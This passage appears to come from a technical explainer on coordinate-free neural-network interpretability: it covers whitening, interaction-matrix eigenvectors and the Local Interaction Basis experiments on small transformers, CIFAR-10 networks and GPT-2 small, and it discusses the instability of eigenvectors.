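4. Drop the directions with zero eigenvalues, which have no effect on the output, and rescale the others.

Whitening undoes any earlier stretching or tilting of the axes but, as the suppressor example showed, does not determine the rotation. The third step uses the model to choose it. Applying an invertible matrix R to the activations first changes the whitened coordinates only by a rotation. The eigenvectors of K rotate in the same way, so the final features are the same, apart from their signs. Bushnaq and colleagues note an exception for repeated eigenvalues. In practice, software needs a rule for which small values count as zero, and the effect of a fixed cutoff applied before whitening depends on the units.

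If the data in the two-feature example fill a square evenly, the interaction basis consists of the sum and the difference in either unit. This basis is invariant to the choice of unit, but it does not separate the function's two parts.

The suppressor model x₁ − 0.5x₂ shows another limitation. Its K has only one nonzero eigenvalue, and the corresponding feature is (x₁ − 0.5x₂)/1.32, the model's output divided by its standard deviation. Any invertible recoding of the two sensors gives the same feature. For a linear model with one output, the most thoroughly coordinate-free description is therefore just the output, rescaled, and an engineer can't learn anything about the second sensor from it.

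### The local interaction basis in practice

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested a variant that needs less computation and uses derivatives of the next layer's features rather than of the final output. Working backwards from the last layer, the method subtracts the mean activation, whitens the activations and drops directions with almost no variance. It then collects the derivatives of all the next layer's features for all inputs and rotates the axes onto the eigenvectors of the K computed from these derivatives. Finally, it drops directions with almost no effect and scales the rest by their importance. In a linear network, each feature then influences only one feature in the next layer. For other networks, the researchers hoped that most interactions would be weak.

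The researchers compared the new basis with PCA by removing the weakest interactions between layers until performance fell. They first tested a small transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113, trained five times from different starting points. Networks usually solve this task with waves of a few frequencies, so a good feature should contain only one frequency. The new basis was better at leaving out directions that later layers ignore. In the middle layer, PCA kept about 14 such directions over the five networks, and the new basis kept 3. But the new basis did not consistently do better at isolating single frequencies. It needed fewer interactions than PCA across the attention layer in all five networks, and across the other layer in three.

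The results were better for small fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. The new basis needed fewer interactions in every layer of all five networks. In each layer, a single direction in this basis separated animals from vehicles, whereas PCA spread the distinction over several directions. In the last layer, a randomly chosen animal and vehicle were in the right order along this direction about 93% of the time, close to the 95% for the network's own output.

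The researchers then set each image's coordinate along this direction to the average for its true category, animal or vehicle. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This is good evidence that the network uses the direction to separate animals from vehicles. The direction may also have other functions, and the category explained only 54% of the variance in the coordinate.

The method largely failed on language models. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, which explained about 97% of their variance, but PCA found similar directions. Most of the other directions in a random sample were uninterpretable. One had its highest values on the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and its lowest on "cos", and neither extreme explained the values in between. In either basis, the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the interactions before the model's loss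 rose by 0.1, which they describe as a relatively large increase. The new basis had a slight, noisy advantage.

TinyStories-1M, a much smaller language model, had consistently sparser interactions in the new basis, but its features were no easier to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the method in its current form cannot be applied to large language models. They suspect that these models represent more features than a layer has dimensions. If so, any basis for the layer has too few axes to give each feature its own, whether or not the axes are perpendicular.

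### What the eigenvectors leave open

Equal eigenvalues leave the directions undetermined. For the model left × right and the images (1, 0) and (0, 1), K is half the identity matrix, so every direction is an eigenvector, but software will still return just two. When eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small change in K can turn the eigenvectors a lot. If the rows of K are (1.01, 0) and (0, 1), the first eigenvector lies along the first axis, but changing the zeros to 0.01 turns it by about 32 degrees. A different sample of data could easily change K this much. The plane spanned by the two eigenvectors is often much more stable, so it is safer to report the plane and its total score.

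Changing the data can also change the eigenvectors, even if the function stays the same. For max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0), if the two features are never both positive and the other three sign combinations are equally common, K is a third of the identity matrix, so every direction is an eigenvector, not just the diagonals. If nearly all inputs have a positive x₁ and a negative x₂, the first eigenvector lies close to the first axis.

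For a single input, K has only one eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue, the gradient's direction. So for one photograph, the setting for which saliency maps were invented, the method assigns all the saliency to one feature and leaves the other axes undetermined. Each additional photograph adds at most one nonzero eigenvalue, so 500 photographs of 10,000 pixels each still leave at least 9,500 axes undetermined.

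Even a stable direction may not mean anything to a person. An eigenvector for photographs is a list of 10,000 numbers, which people usually view as an image, as Koyamada and colleagues did with their digit maps. The image shows the eigenvector's components in the pixel basis. The same eigenvector could look like scattered dots in that basis but have only a few nonzero entries in a wavelet basis.
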